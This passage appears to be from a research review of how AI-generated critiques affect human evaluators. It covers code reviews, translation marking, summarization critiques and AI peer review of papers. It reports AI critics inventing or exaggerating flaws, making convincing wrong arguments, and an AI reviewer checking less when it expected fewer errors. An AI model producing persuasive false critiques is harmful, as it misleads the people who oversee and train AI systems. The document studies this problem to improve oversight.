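The students in Skitka's simulator could settle any doubt about the aid by looking at their gauges. An evaluator can sometimes make a comparable check by running a program or looking up a quotation. Often no such check is available, and the evaluator has to decide from their own knowledge whether, say, a statistical method suits the data.

This changes what a commission error means. In the simulator, it was evidence that someone had failed to check the gauges or had looked at them without taking them in. In critique-assisted review, a conscientious person can examine a false flag for half an hour and still endorse it because they don't know enough to refute it. A commission rate defined by outcomes counts both kinds of error. High excess commission error therefore shows that the critic misled people, but researchers need other evidence, such as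 what the evaluators opened and for how long, before they can attribute it to automation bias.

A critique also differs from an alarm in that it makes an argument, while an alarm carries very little information. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a criticism in which an AI claims that one of the calculations in a physical-sciences paper could fail unpredictably. The AI supports this with a sentence from the paper, a line of the accompanying code and a passage from a software library's documentation, and comments on each.

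Such evidence helps an evaluator check the claim but can also mislead someone who reads it closely. An evaluator who spends longer on a well-written false critique may find it more convincing, whereas a pilot can only benefit from spending longer on an accurate gauge. Some flags are also hard to classify because an argument can be partly right, which is generally not true of an alarm for a specific engine fault.

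### Hard cases

A flag may be true but trivial. Endorsing it is not a commission error, because the flaw exists, but a long list of trivial flaws could still lower the answer's score unfairly. To address this, Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms in stages. The criticisms came from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether it had enough evidence behind it. Rating correctness and significance separately showed that the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but that their correct criticisms were more often significant. McAleese and colleagues also asked about "nitpicks" and fake problems in separate questions.

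Evaluators often leave out trivial flaws, such as typos, because they aren't worth mentioning, and counting these as misses would inflate the omission rate. Researchers should decide in advance how serious a flaw must be to count, and apply the same threshold whether or not the critic flagged the flaw.

A critic may also identify a real flaw but exaggerate it. The simplest approach is to count the flag as correct and record the exaggeration separately, because it may affect the evaluator's score. However, Kim and colleagues list being overly critical of minor issues among the main reasons scientists rated AI criticisms incorrect, so some experts apparently consider a large enough exaggeration false.

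Flags that give the wrong reason are harder to classify. A useful test is whether fixing the problem as described would remove the real flaw. In the file-opening example, the code checks only whether a path begins with "/safedir", so it wrongly accepts "/safedir-old/x". Suppose the critic flags this line but falsely claims that it accepts "/SAFEDIR/x". A programmer might respond by converting the path to lower case before checking it. That would leave the real flaw in place and, on most Linux systems, let in a second wrong directory. The flag is therefore false, and the real flaw is still unflagged. An evaluator who endorses the flag and looks no further makes both errors.

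Coarser measures, which score only the final decision, can't show whether the basis for it was correct. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that a radiologist who correctly recommended a follow-up scan might have been looking at the wrong part of the image. Jain and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which an AI system reaches a wrong verdict but provides accurate evidence. They consider sorting items only by the final verdict a limitation of their study.

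When a critic reports "no problems found" for a flawed answer and the reviewer believes it, the reviewer makes an omission error by the definitions above, because a real flaw goes unreported. The case also resembles a commission error, since the reviewer has accepted a false statement. Researchers should separate these cases from those in which the critic's list of problems is incomplete, because an explicit assurance may discourage searching more than the absence of a flag does. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, the radiologists saw the word "Normal" on the image and heard the experimenter read the result aloud. The study cannot separate the effect of this assurance from that of a missing warning, because it had no condition in which the supposed AI gave no result for an abnormal image while reporting on others.

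Experts sometimes disagree about whether a flaw is real. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more often about whether a critique included a specific known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. Researchers can calculate the error rates both with and without the disputed cases. Suppose experts unanimously reject 15 flags and disagree about another five, and an evaluator endorses six of the rejected flags and four of the disputed ones. The commission rate is 40% without the disputed flags and 50% if they all count as false. A conclusion that holds at only one of these rates depends on whether the disputed flaws are real.

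Experts have to judge each disputed flaw directly, because a reviewer who didn't mention a flaw may have overlooked it rather than rejected it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, criticisms by different human reviewers of the same paper overlapped only 3.1% of the time.

Endorsing a false flag is a commission error even when the score stays the same, whether because the scale is coarse or because an omission error cancels it out, as in the file-opening review. The error does no harm if developers keep only the score, but it does if they use the evaluator's list of problems to train the next critic. Studies should therefore report errors in the list and errors in the score separately.

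### Seeded flaws

Experimenters can use seeded flaws to measure the evaluator's errors as well as the critic's recall. They first confirm that each inserted flaw causes a failure. Evaluators then review the answers, some with a critic and some without, and the experimenters check whether the evaluators list the inserted flaws. They calculate the omission rate from the flaws that the critic doesn't flag. To measure commission errors under the same control, they can add false flags to the critic's list after confirming that the answer doesn't have the reported flaws.

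The main weakness is that seeded flaws differ from natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) measures this difference with AI reviewers of hardware code, which describes a chip's circuits. Twelve models reviewed the same designs containing either mistakes that a language model had made while writing the code or small deliberate changes to correct code, such as a swapped operator. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 seeded ones (1.8%), probably because a swapped operator stands out, while a language model's mistake sits in code that the model generated to look right. Seeding made missed bugs look rarer than they were, but it did not affect the measured rate of false alarms, as the models wrongly rejected about a fifth of the correct designs in both conditions.

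Seeded flaws can also be too hard to catch. McAleese and colleagues had people insert bugs that an AI critic missed at least some of the time, and these bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in the same study. But the natural bugs were an easy sample, because a human reviewer had already found every one of them. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how experimenters create the seeded flaws and where they get the natural ones.

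Better seeds may reduce the problem. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports no evidence that experts could reliably distinguish the bugs a language model had inserted for it from naturally occurring ones. However, bugs that look equally natural once pointed out can still differ in how hard they are to find.

If researchers use natural flaws instead, they need a reliable way to establish which answers are wrong. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models at first appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source, but an audit of the simulations used to judge correctness showed that this apparent weakness was an artefact.

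Comparing assisted and unassisted evaluators on the same seeds removes part of the bias, since an unusually easy flaw is easy for both groups. Some bias remains because if almost everyone would find a seeded flaw with or without an incomplete list, the excess omission error will be close to zero regardless of how the critic affects people's searching. The same happens if almost nobody would find it. Seeds are most informative when unassisted evaluators catch a substantial share of them but not all, which researchers can check in a pilot study before introducing the critic.

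## Missing the flaws the critic did not report

Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether evaluators who have a critic's list of flaws look for others. In one, software developers who started from an AI's code review found few seeded flaws that the review had missed. In the other, translators who started from an AI's error marks were more likely than unassisted translators to mark errors that the AI had missed.

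### Code reviews that start from an AI's list

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review short Java and Python programs. The researchers had seeded the twelve programs with 48 flaws, including duplicated code, inaccurate documentation and logic errors. Of the 72 reviews the developers wrote, 24 started without a list, 24 from a review by GPT-4, and 24 from a complete list of the seeded flaws. The researchers wrote the complete lists themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developers that they were automatically generated. Developers could edit or delete anything on a list and add their own comments.

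| | No list | GPT-4's list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws on the list | none | 42% on average | 100% |
| Seeded flaws in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the list, average | none | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.0 of 4 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
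| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's list made the final reviews longer but did not help catch more of the seeded flaws. Two outside developers rated the seeded flaws as more severe than the other issues GPT-4 reported. One flaw GPT-4 missed was a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. For one program with four seeded flaws, GPT-4 reported no issues.

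The developers lost few flaws by rejecting correct flags. They kept an average of 89% of the issues on GPT-4's lists and nearly all of those on the complete lists. (The averages in the table give 81% for GPT-4, probably because developers cut more from the longer lists.) The flaws missing from their final reviews were therefore mostly ones GPT-4 had not reported.

### What undiminished search would have found

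Developers without a list found half of the seeded flaws. GPT-4's list included 42% of them. If developers with the list had searched just as well for the other 58%, and those flaws had been no harder to find than the rest, they would have found half of them, or 29% of the total. Together with the 42% on the list, they would have found 71%, far more than the 50% they did find.

That figure is too generous, mainly because flaws that an AI misses are often hard for people to find too. In the extreme case, GPT-4 would report only flaws that the developers would have found anyway, so the total would be 50% even if they searched as thoroughly as they would have without its list. A less extreme assumption, that unassisted developers would have found 40% of the flaws GPT-4 missed, gives an expected total of 65%. Reading and checking the list also takes time and attention, and the calculation mixes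 an average with a median.

The experiment is too small to show which figure is right. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of finding a seeded flaw were almost identical with and without GPT-4's list, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about twice. A rise from 50% to 71% would fall just outside that range, while a rise to 65% would fall inside it. The true margin is probably wider, because flaws in the same review are not independent. The researchers acknowledge that their study may be underpowered. The published averages also don't show how often unassisted developers found the specific flaws that GPT-4 missed, which is needed to calculate the excess omission error. Someone could calculate it from the data the researchers released.

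Other studies give mixed evidence on how often people and AI critics miss the same flaws. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on real bugs from open-source projects. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the code was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people found afterwards. The bugs that had escaped human review were also harder for the AI to catch, although the researchers collected the two sets differently.

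Missing content seems to be an exception. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that AI judges of clinical notes are particularly weak at noticing omissions. It contrasts this with a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different, but it suggests that some flaws that critics miss, like the deletions that every system missed in Litvak's test, are no harder for people to catch than other flaws. The assumption behind the 71% is reasonable for such flaws.

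Low overlap between human and AI comments might also suggest that humans and AI miss different flaws. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT made only 10% of the 447 suggestions human reviewers had made about the same code. However, these were suggestions for improving code quality, which depend more on taste than bugs do.

Tufano and colleagues also argue that the AI's list narrowed developers' attention because they commented on fewer different lines in total. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two developers who keep the same flag comment on the same line, which lowers the total even if both search as thoroughly as they would without the list. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition. The total fell mainly because reviews became more alike, which is a problem for anyone who relies on several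 evaluators to catch each other's misses.

Results from the complete lists also suggest that having a list does not always make people stop searching. Developers given a complete list reported an average of 5.6 further issues. Those without a list reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were seeded flaws, leaving about 5.7 others. By this rough count, a short and correct list did not reduce the number of other issues people found. Developers with GPT-4's longer list added 4.7 issues, but that list already included some of the issues they would otherwise have reported.

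The experiment is good evidence that an incomplete list can fail to help developers detect serious flaws, but weaker evidence that the list made them search less.

### Translations with errors the AI did not mark

For *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators to judge machine translations from English into German. A system based on GPT-4 had already marked suspected errors. The translators could change or delete these marks and add their own. They then scored each segment (a sentence or short passage, 18 words long on average) from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the results with judgements made without AI marks.

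The researchers included 12 attention checks in every 100 segments. In each check, they corrupted part of a translation and left that part unmarked. Each translator saw both the corrupted and the original version, in random order.

| | With AI marks | Without AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Translator marked the planted error | 71% | 56% |
| Original scored higher than the corrupted version | 76% | 86% |
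| Average score, original | 75.8 | 79.5 |
| Average score, corrupted version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

The AI's help reduced omission errors from 44% to 29% when measured by the marks, an excess omission error of minus 15 percentage points. But translators with AI marks did worse when measured by the scores.

The two measures can diverge because people don't mark everything they notice. Unassisted translators gave the corrupted version a lower score in 86% of cases but marked the planted error in only 56%. Many probably noticed the error and lowered the score without marking it. Translators who were already editing a set of marks may have been more inclined to add another. If so, the rise from 56% to 71% overstates any improvement in detection.

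Measuring the drop in score may also exaggerate a problem. Translators with AI marks gave the originals lower scores, probably because the AI had marked other errors in them, and this narrowed the gap between originals and corrupted versions. Corrupted versions received the same average score with and without AI marks, so the marks did not make translators more lenient towards the planted errors on average. Even so, a developer who trains a model on the scores would get a slightly weaker signal about the unmarked error.

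### When the AI finds nothing and people add nothing

The AI marked no errors in 23.8% of segments, and translators also marked none in 88% of these. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the AI had high recall. They also suggest saving money by not sending such segments to people.

But translators would produce the same result if they trusted the AI when it marked no errors. Suppose the AI leaves 100 segments unmarked and translators mark errors in 12 of them. If only those 12 contain errors, the AI missed little and the translators caught what it missed. If 30 contain errors, the translators made omission errors in the other 18. The translators add the same number of marks in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires an unassisted baseline or seeded errors.

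The AI's measured recall also depends on which human annotations it is compared with. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, the AI marked an average of 1.51 errors per segment, while unassisted translators marked only 0.45. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) used a similar GPT-4 system and a second AI system on news translations from the same year's research competition. Its professional translators followed a more detailed marking scheme and marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems, so by their standard the AI systems missed most errors.

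Riley and colleagues also had translators revise the AI's marks without knowing where the marks came from. For every 100 AI marks, translators deleted between 25 and 29 and added about 174 of their own when the translation was from Chinese into English, or 202 when it was from English into German. The final totals were about 245 and 277, close to the 270 that translators would have marked on their own.

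These translators clearly kept searching when given an incomplete list, but it is less clear whether they searched as hard as usual. If they did, the total should have risen above 270 had the AI caught some errors they would have missed, and stayed about the same had it caught only errors they would have found anyway. The code reviews are difficult to interpret for the same reason, since we would need to know how much the AI's finds overlap with people's.

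### Why the code and translation results differ

The most likely explanation is that the planted translation errors were much more obvious. In the researchers' example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ends with "squirrels are never". Anyone who reads the sentence will see that something is wrong, so the translation checks mostly test whether people read the text. Finding the seeded code flaws requires analysis. To notice that a number converter uses the wrong base, a person has to know what the code should do, and to notice duplicated code, they may have to compare distant parts of a program.

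The length of the material probably matters too. A translator has to read a segment of 18 words to score it, and so will read the text containing the unmarked error. The programs had between 75 and 528 lines, so a developer could check every comment on GPT-4's list without studying most of the code. Adding an error was also easier for translators, who only had to highlight some text, while developers had to write a comment.

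The checks may also have made translators more vigilant by showing them that the AI had missed something obvious. They accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before a check, but 73% in the document just after one. Students in the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues likewise checked more thoroughly after seeing their aid fail. Developers reviewed at most one program with GPT-4's list, and nothing in the task drew attention to what it had missed. Translators working without such frequent checks might also become less careful.

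Zouhar and colleagues used a system that marks too much rather than too little, because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching for a missed error. This choice explains the difference less convincingly. People who believe that a critic catches nearly everything have more reason to trust the text it leaves unmarked, so they should make more omission errors. High recall could reduce these errors only if the many marks made translators read more closely.

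Expertise doesn't explain much either, since both studies used professionals. But the translators may have had some advantage because they judged text in their native language, while the developers reviewed unfamiliar programs.

These explanations are only plausible, because the two studies differ in all of these ways at once. To separate them, an experiment would have to keep the task fixed and vary how obvious the unflagged flaws are.

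### A newer experiment with unmarked errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on studies of older, non-AI systems for its claim that people overlook problems that automation fails to flag. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) provides some more direct evidence. In this study, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights, while others saw suspected errors highlighted, either by one of two automatic methods or based on edits by other professionals. Before generating the highlights, the researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as swapped numbers and a missing negation.

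Translators without highlights corrected 44% of the planted errors, and those with highlights corrected 60–63%. These totals mix highlighted and unhighlighted errors, but the researchers also report the results for each error. Three errors had no highlight in either language under at least one method. One of them, a wrong acronym, is a poor test because a second wrong acronym in the same segment was highlighted in one language and probably alerted translators to the first.

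The results for the other two errors went in opposite directions. All six translators without highlights corrected a piece of text that had no counterpart in the English, but only three of the six whose highlights did not mark it did. For another wrong acronym, the number who corrected it was one in six without highlights and two in six with highlights that did not mark it. This is far too little data to estimate an omission rate, though the first case shows how large the effect could be for an error people normally catch.

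Edits outside the highlights give conflicting evidence. The Dutch translators with highlights changed 5–11% of the unhighlighted text, depending on the method and the type of document, while those without highlights changed 8–17% of the same text, as one would expect if highlights reduced search. Among the Italian translators, however, the figure was higher with highlights (5–18%) than without (2–7%).

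Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a role. A simpler possibility is chance, since each condition had only three translators per language and the Italians without highlights happened to edit very little. Also, an edit doesn't necessarily correct a real error. The study does show that people can respond very differently to incomplete highlights. Some translators said they disregarded the highlights and checked every sentence themselves because the highlights had missed errors.

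### Why people might search less

When evaluators search less, one possible reason is that a list of flags draws their attention to particular places. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias emphasises the role of attention. Another possible reason is that reading the flags uses up time and concentration. In the code experiment, developers with a complete list spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote a review from scratch.

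People also miss flaws the critic left out because adding them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants made fewer corrections if they had to supply the right figure each time they rejected one. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. These participants were checking wrong suggestions, so the experiment did not measure omission errors as defined here. But the same incentive applies to a critic's list. Keeping a flag takes almost no work, while reporting an unflagged flaw means finding it, understanding it and describing it.

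Searching less can also be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models someone checking an AI's draft, and the model also fits an evaluator who has dealt with a critic's flags and is deciding how long to look for other flaws. Suppose a flaw remains with probability *q* and would take an average of *k* minutes of steady searching to find. After *V* minutes, the chance that an undiscovered flaw remains is *q*e^(−*V*/*k*). If a missed flaw will take up *c* minutes later and a discovered one takes *R* minutes to repair, another minute of searching is worthwhile only while this chance is above *k*/(*c* − *R*).

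With *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. An evaluator who knows that 10% of answers still contain a flaw should search each one for about 12 minutes. If a better critic reduces the share to 2%, about four minutes is enough. In both cases, about 0.85% of answers end up with a missed flaw. The better critic saves time but does not reduce the number of missed flaws, even though the evaluator judges its reliability correctly.

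Evaluators miss many more flaws when they overestimate the critic. If they believe that 2% of answers still contain a flaw when the true figure is 10%, they will search for four minutes and miss flaws in 4.2% of answers, five times as many as they should. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When the reviewer was led to expect a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

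People could easily make this mistake, because checking a critic's flags shows its precision but not its recall. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers on known defects, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the defects. A developer who found most of its comments useful might reasonably but wrongly assume that it was thorough. Similarly, the developers who kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 listed could not tell from the list that it contained fewer than half of the seeded flaws.

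Finally, evaluators may leave some of the work to the critic, as Skitka suggested people do in groups. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, call this social loafing. The partner's reliability seems to matter here too. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier studies of human teams found that people did not loaf when their partner was only moderately reliable, and could even work harder when the partner was poor. That fits the translators who marked many errors beyond the few the AI had marked. It fits the code reviews less well, unless the developers thought GPT-4's list was much more complete than it was.

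## Accepting flaws the critic wrongly reported

Evaluators who have a critic usually list more flaws. The extra flaws may be real ones they would have missed alone, or false ones they accepted from the critic. Saunders and colleagues tried to distinguish the two in 2022, in the first direct test of critiques as an aid to human evaluators.

### The 2022 summarization experiment

Contractors hired by OpenAI looked for flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and the texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. The contractors had no time limit and were told to write as many different criticisms as they could think of, reading only as much of the text as they needed.

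Each text had three summaries. The researchers' best language model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and a deliberately misleading one. The misleading summary had to contain a serious flaw that was hard to detect, and the contractor recorded the flaw. Six other contractors evaluated the summaries, two for each. One evaluator in each pair saw up to eight criticisms from the critic, which was the same model that had written the first summary, and the other worked without the critic.

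Evaluators with the critic made about 50% more criticisms. The number rose for all three kinds of summary and at every level of severity, with the largest increase in minor criticisms.

| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries: share criticised | 54% | 78% |
| Model's summaries: average rating (7 is perfect) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries: planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
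| Misleading summaries: criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Misleading summaries: valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Misleading summaries: invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The planted flaws provide the best evidence that the critic helped, because these flaws were certainly real. The 18-point improvement is about two and a half times its standard error. (The paper's summary describes it as finding the flaws 50% more often, but a rise from 27% to 45% is 67%.)

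The results for the model's own summaries are harder to interpret. Nobody knew in advance which of these summaries had flaws, so the extra criticisms and lower ratings could mean that evaluators noticed more or that they became too harsh. The second possibility is a concern because the critic had to produce criticisms even when a summary was perfect. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading criticism of a good answer may look just like a good criticism of a poor one.

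### More valid criticisms, and more invalid ones

To check whether evaluators were accepting false criticisms, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge each criticism of those summaries. The writers considered 73% of the criticisms valid when evaluators had worked alone and 71% when evaluators had used the critic, which the researchers report as no appreciable decrease. But if the share of invalid criticisms stays the same, their number still rises when evaluators list more criticisms.

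The paper does not give the number of invalid criticisms per summary, but it can be calculated from the published figures. Without the critic, evaluators made 0.62 valid criticisms per summary. If these were 73% of the total, the total was 0.62 ÷ 0.73 = 0.85, which leaves 0.23 invalid ones. With the critic, they made 0.96 valid criticisms. If these were 71% of the total, the total was 0.96 ÷ 0.71 = 1.35, which leaves 0.39 invalid ones. Valid criticisms rose by 0.34 per summary (55%) and invalid ones by 0.16 (about 70%), or roughly one additional invalid criticism for every two additional valid ones.

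Rounding has little effect on this result, since the published figures are consistent with 0.22 to 0.24 invalid criticisms without the critic and 0.38 to 0.40 with it. Sampling error matters more, because the two counts of valid criticisms have standard errors of 0.07 and 0.09 and the paper gives no margin of error for the percentages. Still, the valid share would have had to rise to 81% with the critic for the number of invalid criticisms to stay at 0.23.

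A more serious concern is that the judges had written the summaries. They knew the texts well, but they may have been reluctant to accept criticisms of parts they thought were fine. If they wrongly rejected a fixed share of good criticisms, part of the apparent rise in invalid criticisms would come from there being more good ones to reject. Such judgements were also noisy. In a sample from a related test, a contractor accepted the criticism that a summary "could mention" a group in the story but rejected the criticism that it "should mention" the same group.

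Not every invalid criticism was a commission error, since evaluators also wrote some criticisms themselves. But most criticisms in the assisted condition came directly from the critic, so most of the 0.39 invalid ones were probably false flags that evaluators endorsed. The problem could also be larger than the results on misleading summaries indicate. Each misleading summary contained a serious flaw, so the critic had something real to find. On a sound summary, all of its flags would be false or trivial, and the researchers did not check how often evaluators accepted such flags.

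### Why people accept false flags

Skitka's cockpit studies suggested that people follow false warnings because they do not look at the other evidence or lean towards action. People reviewing a document have further reasons to accept a wrongly reported flaw, including the effort of checking it.

When the critic claims that something is missing, the evaluator may have to search the whole document to prove it wrong. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a peer review of a research paper. The reviewer complained that the method had been tested only on a language model that was not publicly available. In fact, section 5.6 of the paper mentioned a repeat of the test on a public model, and an appendix reported it.

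Song and colleagues collected 9,267 such comments on 217 papers. Depending on the field, the median comment was 17 to 70 words long and the median paper was 8,500 to 14,400 tokens long. GPT-5.5 often failed to spot comments that misstated what a paper said, even when it read the whole paper. Given one accurate comment and one inaccurate one, it rated the accurate one higher 63–68% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

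In the summarization experiment, each additional criticism was associated with about one more minute of work. A minute is enough time to reread a paragraph, but not to search a 2,000-word text for something that might not be there.

Wrongly reported flaws are also harder to reject when they come with a good explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, basing them on Wikipedia articles. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third saw the claims with a verdict and short explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), which was right about 78% of the claims.

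| Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was | Claim only | With passages | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

People who read the wrong explanations did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they did not notice a difference. When asked how they had decided, participants most often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

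Each group had only 16 people, and the standard error of the 14-point gap between 49% and 35% is about eight points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The figures also combine mistakes involving explanations that call a true claim false, which resemble false flags, with mistakes involving explanations that call a false claim true, which resemble a critic's assurance that an answer has no flaws. The experiment supports the idea that a convincing argument can mislead people, but it does not show how often people accept false flags.

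More recent results point the same way. The assistance that Shi and colleagues tested also made people less accurate on items the AI got wrong. And good writing remains a poor guide to whether a criticism is right. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, compared 18 language models with human reviewers of machine-learning papers. Fourteen of the models scored higher than the humans for clarity, but only five scored higher for correctness, including the four strongest commercial models. (An AI model did the scoring, and "correctness" meant agreement with a filtered set of human reviews.)

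Evaluators sometimes accept a false or misguided criticism because they lack the expertise to refute it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one criticism generated by GPT-5.2 was that a particle-physics paper did not document its analysis in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert who assessed it agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the laboratory where the research took place, keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. An evaluator from another field would have little reason to reject this accurate but irrelevant criticism. Ignorance of a field's norms was the most common weakness the scientists described in AI reviews, accounting for 54 of 260 comments.

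Experts often disagree about such cases. Two scientists independently judged whether 908 of the criticisms were correct and agreed on 85.8% of them, mostly because both accepted the large majority. If they rejected criticisms at equal rates, the published agreement statistics imply that when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only a little more than a third of the time. These scientists were specialists in the right subfields. People with less knowledge would presumably find it even harder to identify false criticisms, although some of the disputed ones may not have been false.

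Finally, evaluators may endorse doubtful flags because they want to seem thorough, though the evidence for this is limited and indirect. Saunders and colleagues told evaluators to write as many criticisms as they could, and their paper describes no penalty for wrong ones. Evaluators could copy a flag with one click, and they edited only 15.3% of the flags they used. The instruction alone cannot explain the rise in invalid criticisms, because evaluators without the critic received it too. But the critic made the instruction much easier to follow. Researchers could test this explanation by asking some evaluators for every possible flaw and others only for flaws they would defend.

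### False flags in AI reviews of scientific papers

AI reviews of scientific papers offer the best recent evidence on what wrongly reported flaws look like, because experts have checked many of the criticisms individually. In a study by Kim and colleagues, scientists judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, compared with 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The figure was 92.3% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer and 79.1% for the lowest-rated one. The AI reviews contained an average of 4.2 criticisms each, so there were roughly two incorrect criticisms for every three AI reviews.

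In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. The bias is real, but the paper described a procedure for correcting it and gave an equation for it. An evaluator who knew about the bias might find the criticism especially believable, since only the claim about the paper was wrong. In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that an AI reviewer had reported something missing that was in the paper. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models losing information as they work through many long files.

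Such misreadings are a fairly small part of the problem. Song and colleagues re-examined human and AI criticisms from the same study and found that only 2.5% misstated what a paper said. The figure was 4.8% in their set of reviews of language-technology papers. Many of the other criticisms that scientists had rejected were errors of judgement, for example about whether a concern mattered. Evaluators need expertise to refute these errors, whereas they can refute a misstatement by finding the right passage.

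Tests of AI reviewers often do not measure false flags. Litvak's did not, and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, found that only one of eleven earlier projects had properly checked for them. They therefore ran twelve AI reviewers, some based on newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 15 astrophysics papers, and all but one of them on 15 machine-learning papers. None of the papers had planted errors. Apart from two small, specialised models that performed poorly throughout, every reviewer's share of false flags was below 9% in astrophysics and between 3.5% and 22.7% in machine learning.

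Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Among flags from the stronger systems, 30% of those about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of those about general issues. This is worrying because evaluators are likely to find mathematical objections authoritative and slow to check.

However, Zubeldia and colleagues used AI models and software to decide which flags were false, and they relied on part of their own AI reviewer to check the mathematical ones. Some of the 67% may therefore reflect mistakes by the checker. They also left out vague criticisms and did not count ambiguous cases as false, so their lower overall rates are not good evidence that newer models make fewer false criticisms than those Kim and colleagues studied.

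Some reported flaws have no basis at all. Deng and colleagues gave AI reviewers only the text of each paper, yet every model sometimes commented on the figures. These comments were rare, at fewer than 0.05 per paper. Critics in other fields also invent flaws. CriticGPT, for example, reported bugs that did not exist.

The largest real-world trial produced similar complaints. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a major AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The system used GPT-5, which also checked its own draft for unsupported claims. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews as better than human ones at identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But they also rated the AI reviews as more likely to contain technical errors of their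 own (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38). In written comments, respondents mentioned misread equations and tables.

The survey was voluntary, and authors may be too quick to dismiss criticism of their own work, although here they viewed the AI reviews more favourably than the reviewers did. The summarization experiment showed a similar pattern, with the critic finding more real errors but also making more mistakes.

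### How many false flags people reject

These studies of paper reviews measure how often critics are wrong, not how often evaluators believe them. Evaluators do not accept every flaw a critic reports. In the summarization experiment, they saw up to eight flags per summary but made an average of only 1.35 criticisms of each misleading summary. In an earlier test, the average was 0.74 criticisms without a critic, 1.06 with four flags and 1.31 with eight, so going from four flags to eight added only 0.25 criticisms.

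Some false flags are easy to reject. In a published sample from the same project, a summary used "principals" instead of "principles". Three of the critic's flags suggested the right correction, while two others proposed adding an "l" or an "a". The person assessing them accepted the first three and rejected the other two. The critic had given the rejected flags much lower helpfulness scores, and evaluators in the main experiment could see such scores.

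A commission rate is hard to calculate from these observations because the researchers did not have anyone judge the flags that evaluators left unused. Evaluators endorsed at most 13% of the false flags if each misleading summary had three, and at most 39% if each had only one. People accepted a larger share of false alarms in the prescribing study (64%) and the breast-screening study (51%), although those tasks were very different. Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 reported in the code reviews, but most of those issues may have been real, so this figure is little evidence of how often people accept false ones.

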